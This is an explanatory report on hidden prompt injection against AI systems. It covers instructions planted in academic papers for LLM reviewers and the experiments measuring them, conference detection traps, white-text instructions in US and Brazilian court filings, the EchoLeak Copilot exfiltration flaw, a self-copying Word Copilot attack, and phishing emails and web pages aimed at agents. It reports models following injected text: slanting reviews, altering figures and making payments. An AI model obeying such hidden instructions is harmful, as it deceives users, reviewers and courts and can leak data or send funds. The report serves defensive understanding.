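Lin rejects the claim that the prompts were traps. A real trap would ask for something that exposes the reviewer without helping the author, such as a review of a different paper. The prompts in all 18 papers asked for something that would benefit their authors. The defence also has a practical problem, because an author who receives a glowing review has little reason to report the reviewer.

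ICML took the strictest position. In a statement added to its *Publication Ethics* on 11 July 2025, the organisers called it scientific misconduct to submit a hidden prompt intended to get a favourable review from a language model. They compared it to offering a reviewer a bribe, which is wrong even though the reviewer isn't supposed to take it. On this view, the submission is misconduct even if the prompt fails or the reviewer broke the rules first.

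The organisers had learned of the problem only after choosing that year's papers. A preliminary search found "a handful" of cases among the accepted papers. The organisers let these papers stand because the conference was about a week away and the authors had probably booked their travel, but they reported the authors to the conference's oversight committee and board.

Lin prefers the term "questionable research practice", which covers conduct that is wrong but less serious than misconduct. US research agencies reserve "misconduct" for fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, and Lin wants a label that doesn't require proof of an author's intent. He accepts that a case could come close to misconduct if the deception were provable and had affected an editor's decision. ICML's rule does depend on intent, but a request for a favourable review is good evidence of intent, so the two positions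 differ less than they seem to.

Rules on reviewers' use of AI also vary. Elsevier bans it, while Springer Nature allows it for parts of the process. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence now gives every paper submitted to its main conference an official AI review alongside the human ones, so an author who hides a prompt in a submission there can't claim to be catching a lazy reviewer.

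### A hidden request to reject, in four languages

The largest effect in the published experiments comes from Theocharopoulos, Kulkarni and Magimai.-Doss (2025), in *Multilingual Hidden Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Academic Reviewing*. They took 484 papers accepted by ICML and, at the bottom of each first page, hid an instruction to reject the paper and give it a low score. They wrote the instruction in English and machine-translated it into Japanese, Chinese and Arabic. Llama 3 then gave each version of each paper a score out of ten and a decision, without explanation.

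| Language | Mean change in score | Decision became harsher | Accepted without the instruction but not with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −6.16 | 99.2% | 52.5% |
| Japanese | −5.20 | 99.0% | 52.3% |
| Chinese | −4.20 | 88.0% | 51.9% |
| Arabic | −0.05 | 19.8% | 18.4% |

Theocharopoulos and colleagues write that more than half of the papers Llama 3 first rated as acceptable lost that rating, but their formula for the last column divides by all 484 papers, so the rate among papers it first accepted must be higher. With the English instruction, almost every decision became harsher and every reversal ended in a "strong reject", so Llama 3 probably rejected nearly all the papers it had first accepted.

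The Arabic instruction had no significant effect on the average score, but it changed the decision on 37.0% of the papers. About as many decisions became milder as harsher. Llama 3 ran with settings meant to produce the same output for the same input, so adding an instruction can apparently change the decision even when the model doesn't follow it. This may also explain some of the changed decisions in the other languages.

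Theocharopoulos and colleagues suggest that models follow instructions less reliably in some languages because developers train them mostly in English. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out that software scrambled the Arabic instruction while extracting it from the PDF, which can happen because Arabic runs from right to left. The study doesn't report checking whether the instruction reached Llama 3 intact.

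The model received only the first 6,000 characters of each paper, roughly 1,000 words. Theocharopoulos and colleagues think they may have underestimated the danger, because some hidden instructions might have fallen after the cut. The near-total success of the English instructions suggests that few did. The cut may instead have exaggerated the danger, since it removed most of the paper and left the instruction near the end of what remained. In a real review, the model would receive far more of the paper's genuine text along with the instruction.

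The experiment used one model, one conference and one instruction, which was to do the opposite of what an author would want. It shows that a hidden instruction can dominate a model's verdict, but not how much an author could gain by hiding one.

### Hidden requests for praise

Three other studies tested the kind of request found on arXiv. Each set up the review differently.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Peer Review* (Torrielli, 2025) describes the experiment closest to what a careless reviewer does. The researchers uploaded 100 altered computer science papers to ChatGPT and Gemini through their ordinary websites, in 5,600 trials. The hidden instructions included requests for praise, for harsh criticism, and for output that a conference might use to catch AI reviews. ChatGPT followed 78% of them and Gemini 86%.

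In *Are Large Language Models Better Peer-Reviewers Than Humans?*, Bonifazi, Buratti and colleagues tested three models on 200 accepted and 200 rejected papers from two leading machine learning conferences. The models reviewed each paper with and without a hidden request for strong acceptance on every page.

In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5-mini review 1,441 papers. They compared a general request for a positive review with more specific ones, such as a demand for a score of ten.

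| Study | Model | Hidden request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torrielli | ChatGPT | Positive review | Followed 93% of the time |
| Torrielli | Gemini | Positive review | Followed 86% of the time |
| Bonifazi and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | Strong acceptance | Mean score rose by 0.32 |
| Bonifazi and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Strong acceptance | Mean score rose by 0.40 to 0.45 |
| Bonifazi and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Strong acceptance | No significant change |
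| Zhu and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | Positive review | Mean score rose by about 0.35 |
| Zhu and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | Score of ten | Gave a ten 30% of the time |

Bonifazi and colleagues found that a hidden positive prompt raised the average score significantly on two of the three models, though by less than half a point. They describe the effect more negatively in their abstract, writing that such a prompt "often fails to raise scores" and sometimes lowers them. The clearest penalty went to a single paper, which GPT-4o mini scored one out of ten after detecting the hidden prompt and objecting to it in the review.

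### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the studies measured. Torrielli counted the reviews that did what the hidden text asked, while the other studies compared scores with and without it. A chatbot may praise a paper anyway, so a high rate of positive reviews doesn't show how many of them the hidden text caused. Torrielli's comparison with the tone of human reviews doesn't show this either, because models tend to write more favorable reviews than people do. Hidden text that asks for harsh criticism is a better test, since chatbots seldom write harsh reviews unprompted. ChatGPT complied with that request 53% of the time and Gemini 79%.

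Generous scoring also limits how far a request for praise can raise a score. In Zhu and colleagues' study, GPT-5-mini gave the unaltered papers an average of 6.86, compared with 5.70 from human reviewers. With an acceptance threshold of 5.0, the model would have accepted 479 of 500 papers that the conference had rejected. Llama 3 must have started high too, because its scores fell by more than six points on average. A request to reject could therefore move these scores much further than a request for praise could. High starting scores can't be the whole explanation, though, because Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores started below five and still didn't move.

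The wording of the hidden request seems to matter a great deal. GPT-4o mini raised its average score by only a third of a point when Bonifazi and colleagues asked for strong acceptance, but it gave a ten to nearly 57% of papers when Zhu and colleagues asked for that score. The studies also used different papers and reviewer prompts, which may explain part of the gap. However, GPT-5-mini showed the same contrast within a single study, where it gave a ten in 30% of cases when the hidden request demanded that score, and never when the request was general or absent.

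A reviewer's prompt can outweigh an author's hidden instructions. When Bonifazi and colleagues explicitly asked for a rejection, GPT-4o mini's average score for one conference's papers fell from 5.54 to 4.03, and hidden text raised it only to 4.54. The hidden text made no significant difference with either Gemini model. In a small test, Lin also found that hidden prompts had no effect when he asked for critical comments. Zhu and colleagues told their model to be critical and gave it reference papers for each score, which may have weakened their general hidden request.

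The newer model resisted better in two of these comparisons. Gemini 2.0 Flash was unaffected where Gemini 1.5 Flash was not, and GPT-5-mini gave the demanded ten about half as often as the older GPT-4o-mini. Some of this resistance may only reflect familiarity with a well-known prompt. Cursor's *Hidden AI prompt in academic papers proves effective* describes an informal test by a Dutch news agency in which ChatGPT recognised a paper from the news coverage and called its hidden prompt an integrity violation. After the agency reworded the prompt, ChatGPT recommended a "strong accept" for the same paper. The test covered only one paper and a handful of replies, but it shows why testing only a publicised prompt can make a model look safer than it is.

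The position of the hidden instruction had a moderate effect in one study and a small one in another. Torrielli reports that instructions at the beginning of a paper succeeded more often than those at the end, by about 14 percentage points on ChatGPT and 10 on Gemini. In Zhu and colleagues' study, 62.7% of papers scored an eight with the instruction on the first page, 59.2% with it in the middle and 61.1% with it on the last page. Repeating the instruction up to nine times did not make it more effective.

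AI scores also vary by chance. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports on a University of Auckland study in which several models each reviewed the same conference papers ten times. The most consistent model, GPT-6 Sol, gave the same scores all ten times for only 56.5% of the papers. An average over hundreds of papers can still reveal a small effect from hidden instructions, but a changed score on a single paper is weak evidence of one.

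### Results on models from 2026

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers of ICML 2026 tested leading models shortly before the submission deadline. They hid harmless instructions in papers to use particular phrases in the review, and most of the models complied more than 80% of the time. A request for a phrase is easier to satisfy than a request for an undeserved verdict, so the 80% figure doesn't carry over to prompts that ask for praise. *LongPIBench* did test requests for a high score, but its average for GPT-5.6 combines peer review with three other document tasks.

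An author may not need a hidden instruction to sway an AI reviewer. Gal (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, used AI to rewrite papers' abstracts to appeal to AI reviewers, without changing the science. The strongest version raised ratings by 1.31 points out of ten on Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 on GPT 5.4 Mini. It succeeded in about 38% of cases, and in more than half of those where the AI reviewer had first suggested rejection. Rewriting the abstract of a ten-page paper took about five minutes and cost a dollar.

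Like the hidden keywords in résumés, a flattering abstract isn't prompt injection under the narrow definition. It is also harder to police than invisible text, which a conference can forbid and search for, because the abstract is visible to everyone and looks like ordinary editing.

### Conferences that hid their own instructions

ICML's July 2025 statement made an exception for hidden prompts that detect whether reviewers are using language models. The conference used such prompts itself the following year. They work the same way as the authors' attacks, but are meant to leave a trace in the review without changing its verdict.

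ICML 2026 had two policies on using language models in peer review. One banned them entirely, while the other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own text. The organisers applied the ban only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they would accept either policy.

Before sending out each paper, the organisers drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in it to include both in any review. The list allows about 14 billion pairs, so a reviewer was very unlikely to use the right two by coincidence. Agarwal and colleagues estimated a 0.0001 chance of even one false accusation across all the reviews written under the ban. A person also checked every flagged review, in case the reviewer had merely mentioned the hidden text.

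The organisers flagged 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers. Of these reviewers, 398 were authors whom ICML required to review other people's papers. The conference rejected the 497 papers linked to them, about 2% of all submissions. It also deleted the flagged reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had used a language model for more than half of their reviews. The rejections also affected co-authors who may have had nothing to do with the reviews.

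Agarwal and colleagues say they acted because the reviewers had broken a rule they had explicitly accepted and because peer review depends on trust; they weren't judging the quality of the reviews. They avoided general detectors of AI-written text. Kim and colleagues mention a test of five such detectors on 50,156 reviews, in which the detectors often classed human reviews as AI-written when a model had only polished them. At a large conference, even a low error rate would produce hundreds of false accusations.

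The trap's designers acknowledged that it could catch only careless reviewers. News of it spread early in the review period, and a reviewer who found the instruction could remove it or edit the phrases out of the review. In the anonymous survey that Kim and colleagues ran afterwards, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model. Authors had insisted on the ban for 29.4% of the main-track papers, so if every paper received a similar number of reviews, the 795 flagged reviews were at most 3% or 4% of those written under it. The survey counted reviewers rather than reviews, and many of those who admitted using a model may never have pasted its text into a review, but the gap between the two percentages is still wide enough to suggest that most violations went unnoticed.

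Kim and colleagues also found that the choice of policy barely affected the outcome. In a randomised comparison, the conference accepted 27.0% of papers under one policy and 26.5% under the other, and average scores were almost identical. This gives little support to the idea that limited AI help distorts decisions, so the main arguments for enforcement are consent, confidentiality and honesty. It doesn't show that AI reviews are harmless, because many reviewers broke the ban and the permissive policy didn't let a model judge the paper.

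NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, hid instructions in the papers for its 2026 meeting to catch reviewers who upload submissions to chatbots. It forbids this because it breaches confidentiality. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the organisers declined to discuss the method in detail because doing so would make it less effective. They don't appear to have published how many reviewers they caught.

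Some reviewers objected. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, argued that "treating your reviewers as suspects" does not create a healthy reviewing culture. Sara Atito of the University of Surrey found the same prompt in all four papers she was reviewing and in the conference's copy of her own paper. She called it a poor mechanism that puts too much blame on reviewers and does not address the larger problems of peer review.

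Auer's experience also showed that reviewers can wrongly blame a paper's authors for a hidden prompt. He sometimes converts papers to Word files, which made the hidden text visible, and he rejected the first paper because he thought its authors had planted the prompt. He reversed his decision after finding hidden text in a second paper and reading about the practice online. He worries that other reviewers made the same mistake and didn't correct it. The organisers said they were telling reviewers who reported a prompt not to penalise the paper, but this doesn't help authors whose reviewers don't report it.

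Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML and shared the method with NeurIPS, told The Transmitter that researchers had given it "overwhelming support" because they were tired of colleagues pasting in AI-written reviews. But the method may stop working. Torrielli points out that it depends on the same weakness the dishonest authors exploit, so a model trained to ignore instructions in a manuscript would also ignore the conference's.

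## A court filing with instructions in white text

In 2025, reports of white text in academic papers led Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana judge, to wonder whether litigants might hide instructions in court filings the same way. Judges and clerks were starting to use language models to summarise filings and check them against court rules. Schlegel's *Are We Reading the Same Brief?* explains that such a tool may read a file's whole text layer, while the judge sees only the page. It might also confuse a direction in a standing order (a judge's general requirements) with one that a party has hidden in a brief.

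Schlegel imagined that a summary could lean towards one side's argument, an automated check could approve a defective filing, or software that sorts cases by urgency could move one to the front. He called this a thought exercise and said that he was no expert in AI security and that vendors might already be removing hidden text.

Some lawyers then ran informal tests. According to Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings*, some models quickly pointed out the hidden text, but others didn't. Techdirt gives no figures. A model that didn't mention the text may have obeyed it, ignored it, or never received it because the software dropped it during conversion.

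### What the plaintiff hid

The first known American case came about a year after Schlegel's warning. Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, was suing the New York Bariatric Group, a weight-loss surgery provider, in Connecticut Superior Court on claims that included privacy violations and discrimination. He had asked for a default, a finding against a defendant who hasn't taken a required step in the case, and the chief clerk had denied the request.

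On 24 July 2026, Elliott filed what he called a "Final and Conclusive Motion for Default". It contained white text in 3-point type below the heading and again at the end. The text instructed any AI model that processed the document to agree with it and to help reverse the clerk's decision. A second filing that day contained a shorter version of the instructions.

This was indirect prompt injection. The hidden text contained no false reply and no order to ignore earlier instructions, so it was closest to the naive attack in Yupei Liu's benchmark. It also left the reader's task mostly intact, since a model asked to summarise the motion could still have produced a summary, though one slanted towards Elliott.

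### How the court noticed it

The two filings seemed to have more blank space than Elliott's others, and a closer look revealed the text. Accounts differ on who saw it first. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* credits someone working for the court. Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026), written by the lawyer who publicised the case, says Judge Walter Spader Jr. spotted the gaps while going through the filings on paper. The court's order attributes the discovery to "the Court", which could mean the judge or someone working for the court. Both articles agree that a person found the text without a detector.

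On 31 July, Spader ordered Elliott to explain why the court should not punish him, and warned him about concealing text. That afternoon, Elliott emailed the defendant's lawyers about the 4 August hearing, so he knew about it. He then filed another document with hidden text, this time a nonsensical message. On the morning of the hearing, he filed two more. One hid a greeting that said he hoped the reader couldn't see it, and the other hid a link to a clip from the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*.

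None of these later messages contained instructions for a model, so they weren't prompt injection. Spader drew the same distinction but still counted them against Elliott, who had kept hiding text after an explicit warning.

### The audit defence

Elliott told the court that he had acted as a "dutiful citizen" auditing its AI systems. Some earlier orders had contained only the word "DENIED", and he wanted to know whether anyone was reading his filings. He said he had copied part of the instruction into the second filing by mistake and had added the later messages as a joke. Spader didn't believe the explanation.

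In an email to 404 Media, Elliott argued that the hidden instruction could have had only two outcomes. Nobody would ever discover it if the court used no AI, but if the court did use AI, the system would encounter the instruction and so confirm that it had processed the document.

The first prediction was wrong, since a person discovered the text without AI. The second doesn't account for a model that might follow the instruction without anyone noticing. Elliott would then have seen only a favourable ruling, which he couldn't have told apart from an ordinary win. In a real audit, he would have asked for something harmless and easy to recognise, like ICML's hidden phrases, but he asked for a result that would help him.

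### The judge's reasoning

Spader issued a 14-page decision on 6 August, which *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes at length. A filing is a message to both the court and the opposing party, and Spader reasoned that its integrity depends on the reader seeing what the filer wrote. He compared the hidden instruction to an *ex parte* communication, in which one side contacts the judge without the other side's knowledge. The defendant could not answer an argument it couldn't see. Spader also compared hiding the instruction to arranging for an automated agent to contact a juror secretly during a trial.

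The concealment also counted as evidence of bad intent. If Elliott had wanted to address the court's possible use of AI, he could have done so in visible text, and the defendant could have replied.

Connecticut already had a rule on AI, but it didn't cover this conduct. Section 4-9 of the state's Practice Book, published on 23 June 2026, requires people who use generative AI in court documents to verify the citations, legal authorities and evidence it produces. The rule deals with mistakes in a model's output, such as invented cases, whereas Elliott had tampered with the input to somebody else's model. Spader wrote that the drafters had hardly imagined such conduct.

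Spader therefore relied on older principles. Everyone who files a document in Connecticut certifies that they are acting in good faith, parties owe the court a duty of candour, and judges have inherent authority to protect their own proceedings. He found no American decision that directly addressed the issue. In June, the Connecticut Supreme Court had sanctioned a lawyer over citations fabricated by AI. Spader distinguished that case because Elliott had acted deliberately, not negligently (Bush and Gray, 2026, *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*).

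Spader took away Elliott's right to file electronically, so Elliott must now file every document on paper at the clerk's office. His lawsuit continues, and he paid no fine. QLS Proctor's *Self-rep sanctioned for hiding AI prompts in pleadings* (2026) reports that the order also lets him keep using AI to prepare filings if he checks what it produces. Spader welcomed such use, especially by people who can't afford a lawyer.

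### Whether the text could have changed the ruling

Spader wrote that the hidden text had no effect on a ruling because the court doesn't use AI to review filings, but he still punished the litigant because "the wrong lies in the attempt". Zeller, in *First U.S. Court Sanctions a Litigant for Hiding AI Instructions*, adds that Spader denied the motion on its merits while working from a printed copy. A printed page has no text layer, so the instruction had no obvious way to affect that decision.

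The court does use AI for other work. While preparing the sanctions decision, Spader used Google's Gemini to translate a foreign ruling and an AI feature of the legal database Westlaw to check his authorities. Neither task required giving Elliott's motion to a model.

It isn't known whether any other reader's AI system processed the motion before the court found the text. The instruction was written for every model, not just the court's, and Harris Beach Murtha points out that the possible targets included the defendant's lawyers. Law firms now routinely put an opponent's documents through AI tools. A slanted summary might have led the defence to overlook a weakness in the motion, even if the judge read the whole motion on paper.

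It is also not known whether the instruction would have worked on a court's summarisation tool. 404 Media uploaded the motion to ChatGPT and asked it to decide the case, and ChatGPT ruled against Elliott. When asked whether the filing contained a prompt injection, ChatGPT replied that it had noticed the text and ignored it. This is weak evidence of resistance, because the reporters describe one test of one chatbot and no comparison with a clean copy, and the motion may have been poor enough to fail anyway. A model's account of what influenced its answer is also unreliable. The test also asked for a ruling rather than a neutral summary, where a slant would be harder to spot.

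### A Brazilian court whose software caught the text

The foreign ruling that Spader translated came from a Brazilian labour court, which dealt with a similar attempt on 12 May 2026. Two lawyers had put white text in a petition. According to Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* (2026), the text instructed the court's AI to review the petition without challenging it, regardless of its other instructions. That makes the text closer to the context-ignoring attack than Elliott's was.

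This court used AI to review filings, and its tool detected and blocked the hidden text. Bush and Gray report that the court fined the lawyers 10% of the value of the claim and referred them for professional discipline. Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection* puts the fine at $16,000.

The Brazilian case is better evidence that a court's software can face a real attack, since a working system received the instruction. It also shows that such a system can detect one. But a successful attack would probably leave no public record, so two failed attacks can't show how often courts' tools resist them.

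### What a court has that other recipients may lack

A court usually knows who is responsible for a filing. Elliott's name was on the motion, he had certified his good faith, and he admitted at the hearing that he had put the instruction there. Responsibility is less clear when a party files a document that someone else wrote. Spader warned that an opponent's evidence, a witness statement or an expert report could contain hidden text, and the lawyer who submits such a document may not know about it.

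In court, the opposing party also has a reason to inspect the file, since a defendant receives the plaintiff's motion and benefits from exposing any misconduct in it. A job applicant's rivals never see the résumé, and an author's competitors don't normally see the copy sent to reviewers. In Elliott's case, however, the court found the text first. This safeguard works only if the other side looks at the file itself, and lawyers who rely on an AI summary may be misled by the hidden text. Holland & Hart's *Hidden in Plain Sight* advises litigators to check filings and evidence for invisible text.

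Many filings are also public, so outsiders can check them for hidden text, which they can't do with the résumés in an employer's database. 404 Media downloaded Elliott's documents from the court's website and found the hidden passages itself.

Finally, a court can punish the author. An employer can reject an applicant and a conference can reject a paper, but a judge can fine people, restrict how they file and refer lawyers to the bodies that license them. The Connecticut decision shows that a judge can impose a penalty without proof that a model followed the text or even received it.

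The US patent office has some of the same powers. It can strike out a document, end the proceedings or refer the applicant's representative for discipline. A court could later make the patent unenforceable, but this requires strong proof that the applicant intended to deceive the office and that the deception mattered. Bush and Gray note that the office charges applicants extra if they don't submit the main parts of an application as a word-processor file, and that examiners search this text with AI. The office also charges a separate $400 fee for filing on paper, so it can't practically copy Spader's remedy. Patent examination normally has no opposing party to read each document as it arrives. The risk may be lower than Bush and Gray suggest if the search tool only compares texts, because hidden words could then distort its results but couldn't give it instructions.

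### Whether sanctions deter

Spader wrote that without a sanction the behaviour would continue. He described the penalty as the narrowest measure that would reliably deal with the conduct. He wanted to stop the abuse without shutting a self-represented person out of court. Above the Law, a legal news site, called his response "remarkably mild", and Techdirt also wrote that Elliott got off lightly.

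Elliott objected that someone could still put pale grey text on a paper filing, which the clerk's office would later scan. The law firm Alston & Bird says paper filing will prevent further injections because the tactic is inherently digital. The sanction does block what Elliott did, because white text leaves no ink on white paper for a scan to pick up. Faint grey text might survive scanning, but a careful reader could also see it on the page.

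The evidence on deterrence comes from one man. Elliott kept hiding text after the order of 31 July, but the later messages were jokes, so the order may have stopped him from trying to influence a model. He may not be typical. Lawyers risk their careers as well as a fine, because rules of professional conduct require them to be honest with the court and fair to opponents, while self-represented litigants have no licence to lose and some may be convinced that the court has already wronged them. Spader suggested that AI tools can encourage this belief, because they tend to agree with the user and may persuade someone with a weak argument that a loss was illegitimate.

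A penalty also deters people only if they expect to be caught. According to Techdirt, hidden text is trivially easy to find once somebody looks, but a busy court that relies on summaries may not look. Thomson Reuters' *When a filing says one thing to the judge* reports that Schlegel, commenting on the Connecticut case, wants tools to show suspicious text to a person instead of letting it affect the output unnoticed. Such tools would protect the summary and make punishment more likely.

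In his decision, Spader told lawyers and self-represented parties to review what they feed into AI systems as well as what comes out. The decision is unpublished and comes from a trial court, so judges elsewhere may find it persuasive but don't have to follow it. Bush and Gray expect lawyers who hide instructions to face sanctions under existing federal rules too, and warn that lawyers who don't screen incoming documents may breach their duty of competence.

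## Emails and office files read by assistants that can act

A language model that can act through tools, called an agent, can do damage before anyone reads its answer, whereas a slanted summary of a court filing causes harm only if a judge or lawyer relies on it. If the agent can edit files, make payments or contact other computers, an instruction in a document can lead directly to a leak or a fraudulent payment.

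The danger grows with the assistant's permissions. Arntz (2026) explains in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant* that an assistant that only summarises an inbox can mislead its user about which messages matter. One with more permissions might also disclose sensitive information or take actions the user never approved.

Willison (2025) uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three features that together let an attacker steal data: access to private information, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send information out. An email assistant almost always has the first two, because a mailbox mixes private messages with messages from strangers. Microsoft discovered in 2025 that the third is easier to overlook.

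### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into Outlook, Word, Teams and other Microsoft office software. When a user asks a question, Copilot searches the emails and files the user can open, adds relevant passages to the prompt and writes an answer. In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Aim Security found a flaw, which became known as EchoLeak, that let an outsider exploit this process with a single email.

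*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attacker who had no account at the victim's organisation and couldn't query Copilot. The attacker only had to get an email into an employee's mailbox. If the employee later asked Copilot something that made it retrieve that email, Copilot could follow the instructions inside. Copilot couldn't send emails itself, but it would put private information into its answer in a form that sent the information to the attacker as soon as the answer appeared on the screen.

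Security writers call the attack "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to open the email or click a link, but the attack couldn't steal anything unless the employee used Copilot.

The attack put at risk whatever Copilot could retrieve for that employee. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* lists emails, OneDrive files, Teams chats and internal SharePoint documents. The employee was allowed to see this material, so Copilot didn't need to break into anything. This made Copilot a confused deputy in David C's sense, since it used the employee's access on behalf of an attacker.

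Microsoft already had a classifier for injected instructions, a filter for links in Copilot's answers and limits on which servers its interface could contact. The researchers got past all three. They reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft finished deploying a fix in May 2025. According to the entry on GCVE, a public database of vulnerabilities, Copilot runs only on its provider's servers, so customers didn't have to install anything.

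Microsoft published its advisory on 11 June under the catalogue number CVE-2025-32711. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw as critical, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

No victims of EchoLeak are known, and The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw maliciously. Reddy and Gujral call it a "real-world" exploit, by which they mean that it worked on a product companies were using. A victim would have seen little sign of a leak, so most of the evidence of an attack would have been in Microsoft's records.

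Willison describes EchoLeak as an extended version of attacks that researchers had already shown in about a dozen products.

### Word documents that pass on their instructions

EchoLeak could expose private information, while a later flaw in Copilot for Word could corrupt the documents people write with it. On 28 July 2026, Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, published his findings in En Klype Salt's *Context Collapse, Part 3*.

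The attack starts when a user gives Copilot a document as source material for a new one. If the source contains hidden instructions, Copilot may treat them as part of the user's request. It may then alter the new document as the attacker wants and copy the hidden instructions into it.

In Måløy's example, an employee downloads a market analysis from a trusted website that an attacker has compromised. When the employee uses it to draft a financial report, Copilot changes the company's figures. The same thing happens when a colleague later uses that report as a source for another one, and by then the attack no longer depends on the website or the original file.

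Måløy calls this a worm, an attack that copies itself from one host to the next, and Willison (2026) calls it a full self-replicating worm. An earlier research project, Morris II, had shown prompts that copied themselves between email assistants. Måløy describes his case as one of the first public demonstrations in a mainstream office suite.

Comparing the attack to a computer worm may exaggerate how fast it would spread. Gridinsoft's *Copilot Word AI Worm Can Spread Hidden Prompts Between Documents* points out that nobody has shown that simply opening or sharing a file triggers it. At each step, someone has to choose an affected document as a source and ask Copilot to write from it. A report that many teams reuse could still affect many documents. The attack also needs no macros, malware or code execution, according to TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow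 into Copilot*, so software that looks for malicious code may miss it.

Måløy reported the problem to Microsoft on 6 March 2026, and Microsoft confirmed it on 31 March. A new editing feature, released on 3 April, stopped the original version of the attack. By 9 April, Måløy had a different version that worked on the new feature and altered financial figures. On 14 July, Microsoft upgraded the underlying model to GPT-5.5. The next day, Måløy got the attack to work and copy itself again with GPT-5.6, the latest model available.

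He originally gave Microsoft 90 days before publication, and two extensions brought the total to 144. The attack still worked when he published. He argued that organisations could not protect themselves from a risk they didn't know about, but he withheld the exact text of the attack, as The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers* reports.

At publication, Microsoft had no robust fix for this kind of attack, and customers could only reduce their exposure. Måløy advises them to treat outside documents as untrusted, check them before giving them to Copilot, and carefully review what Copilot writes. A reviewer who knows the correct figures could catch a changed one, but would probably miss hidden instructions that Copilot had copied into the file.

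According to Gridinsoft, Måløy's report contains no public evidence of attacks on real organisations.

The Word flaw is probably harder to fix than EchoLeak. EchoLeak needed a route from Copilot's answer to an outside server, and a company can close such a route. In Word, the damage is in the document's text, which Copilot is meant to write.

### Phishing emails for a person and an assistant

Researchers found both Copilot flaws and reported them to Microsoft. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four more research teams that broke AI agents in different ways within ten days in July 2026. A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for indirect injection against agents.

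Criminals had already been putting hidden instructions in emails, mostly to get past security software. Scholten and Filar of Sublime Security wrote in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (June 2026) that almost all the injections the company was seeing in real attacks tried to make AI security tools judge a message harmless. An early example is a fake Booking.com invoice from September 2025. According to SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners*, its hidden text told a language model to classify the email as benign.

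Some phishing emails contain hidden text without instructions. OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026) describes a finding by the security company Barracuda that attackers added harmless hidden text to more than a million emails to get them past filters. Like hidden keywords in résumés, this isn't prompt injection under the narrow definition, so the number of emails isn't a measure of how common prompt injection is.

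Sublime Security's *Prompt injection attacks don't look like what you're seeing in social media* explains that text copied from a genuine newsletter could change a filter's verdict on an email if the other warning signs are weak. In its example, Sublime's software still caught the email.

By October 2026, attackers were also writing phishing emails for the AI assistants that summarise people's inboxes. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign that Barracuda analysed. The email had a password-protected attachment that led to malware or the theft of login details, and hidden instructions that could make an assistant's summary present the email as legitimate or urgent. Someone who had ignored the email might then go back to it because of the summary. Apollo Raines, the developer of an AI code review service, told Arntz that people have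 learned to distrust email but not their AI assistants.

Barracuda also described an invoice email with hidden instructions for the assistant to add a false priority task to its summary. The task was to change a supplier's payment details, which could lead an employee to pay the attacker.

A similar campaign appeared on 22 October. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes fake invoices for about $88,000 from a supposed cybersecurity company, most of them sent to financial controllers. The senders posed as founders or chief executives of the target organisations and offered a discount that would soon expire. The emails also contained hidden instructions for an AI agent reading the inbox.

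These reports are evidence only of attempts. Barracuda didn't say how widespread its campaign was, and an assistant's software may drop the hidden text during conversion. Even if a financial controller paid one of the invoices, the visible part of the email alone might have caused the payment. Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email* (May 2026) put the number of confirmed victims of prompt injection at only a handful.

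### Web pages aimed at agents

Attackers can also leave instructions on a website and wait for an agent to visit. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, Mascellino (2026) reports on two such campaigns that the security company Zscaler discovered. In both, the attackers manipulated search results to make their pages easier to find.

One site imitated the documentation for a programming library. Hidden text told visiting agents that they had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, and directed the payment to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. The attacker also tried to cheat human programmers through the site. The other site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and instructed agents to treat it as genuine.

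Zscaler tested its own agent on these sites with 26 different language models. On the first site, four models made the payment, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini. On the second, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the fake site as legitimate when they had no trusted reference for the real one. No model made this mistake when it could compare the fake site with the genuine one.

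The campaigns were real, but agents made the payments in Zscaler's test environment. These payments show that some agents would have paid, but not that any user lost money.

Microsoft describes legitimate businesses that use related methods, embedding prompts meant to influence which sources an assistant remembers and recommends. It says the effect varies by platform and has changed as assistants have gained protections.

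### INFUSE and its 19 models

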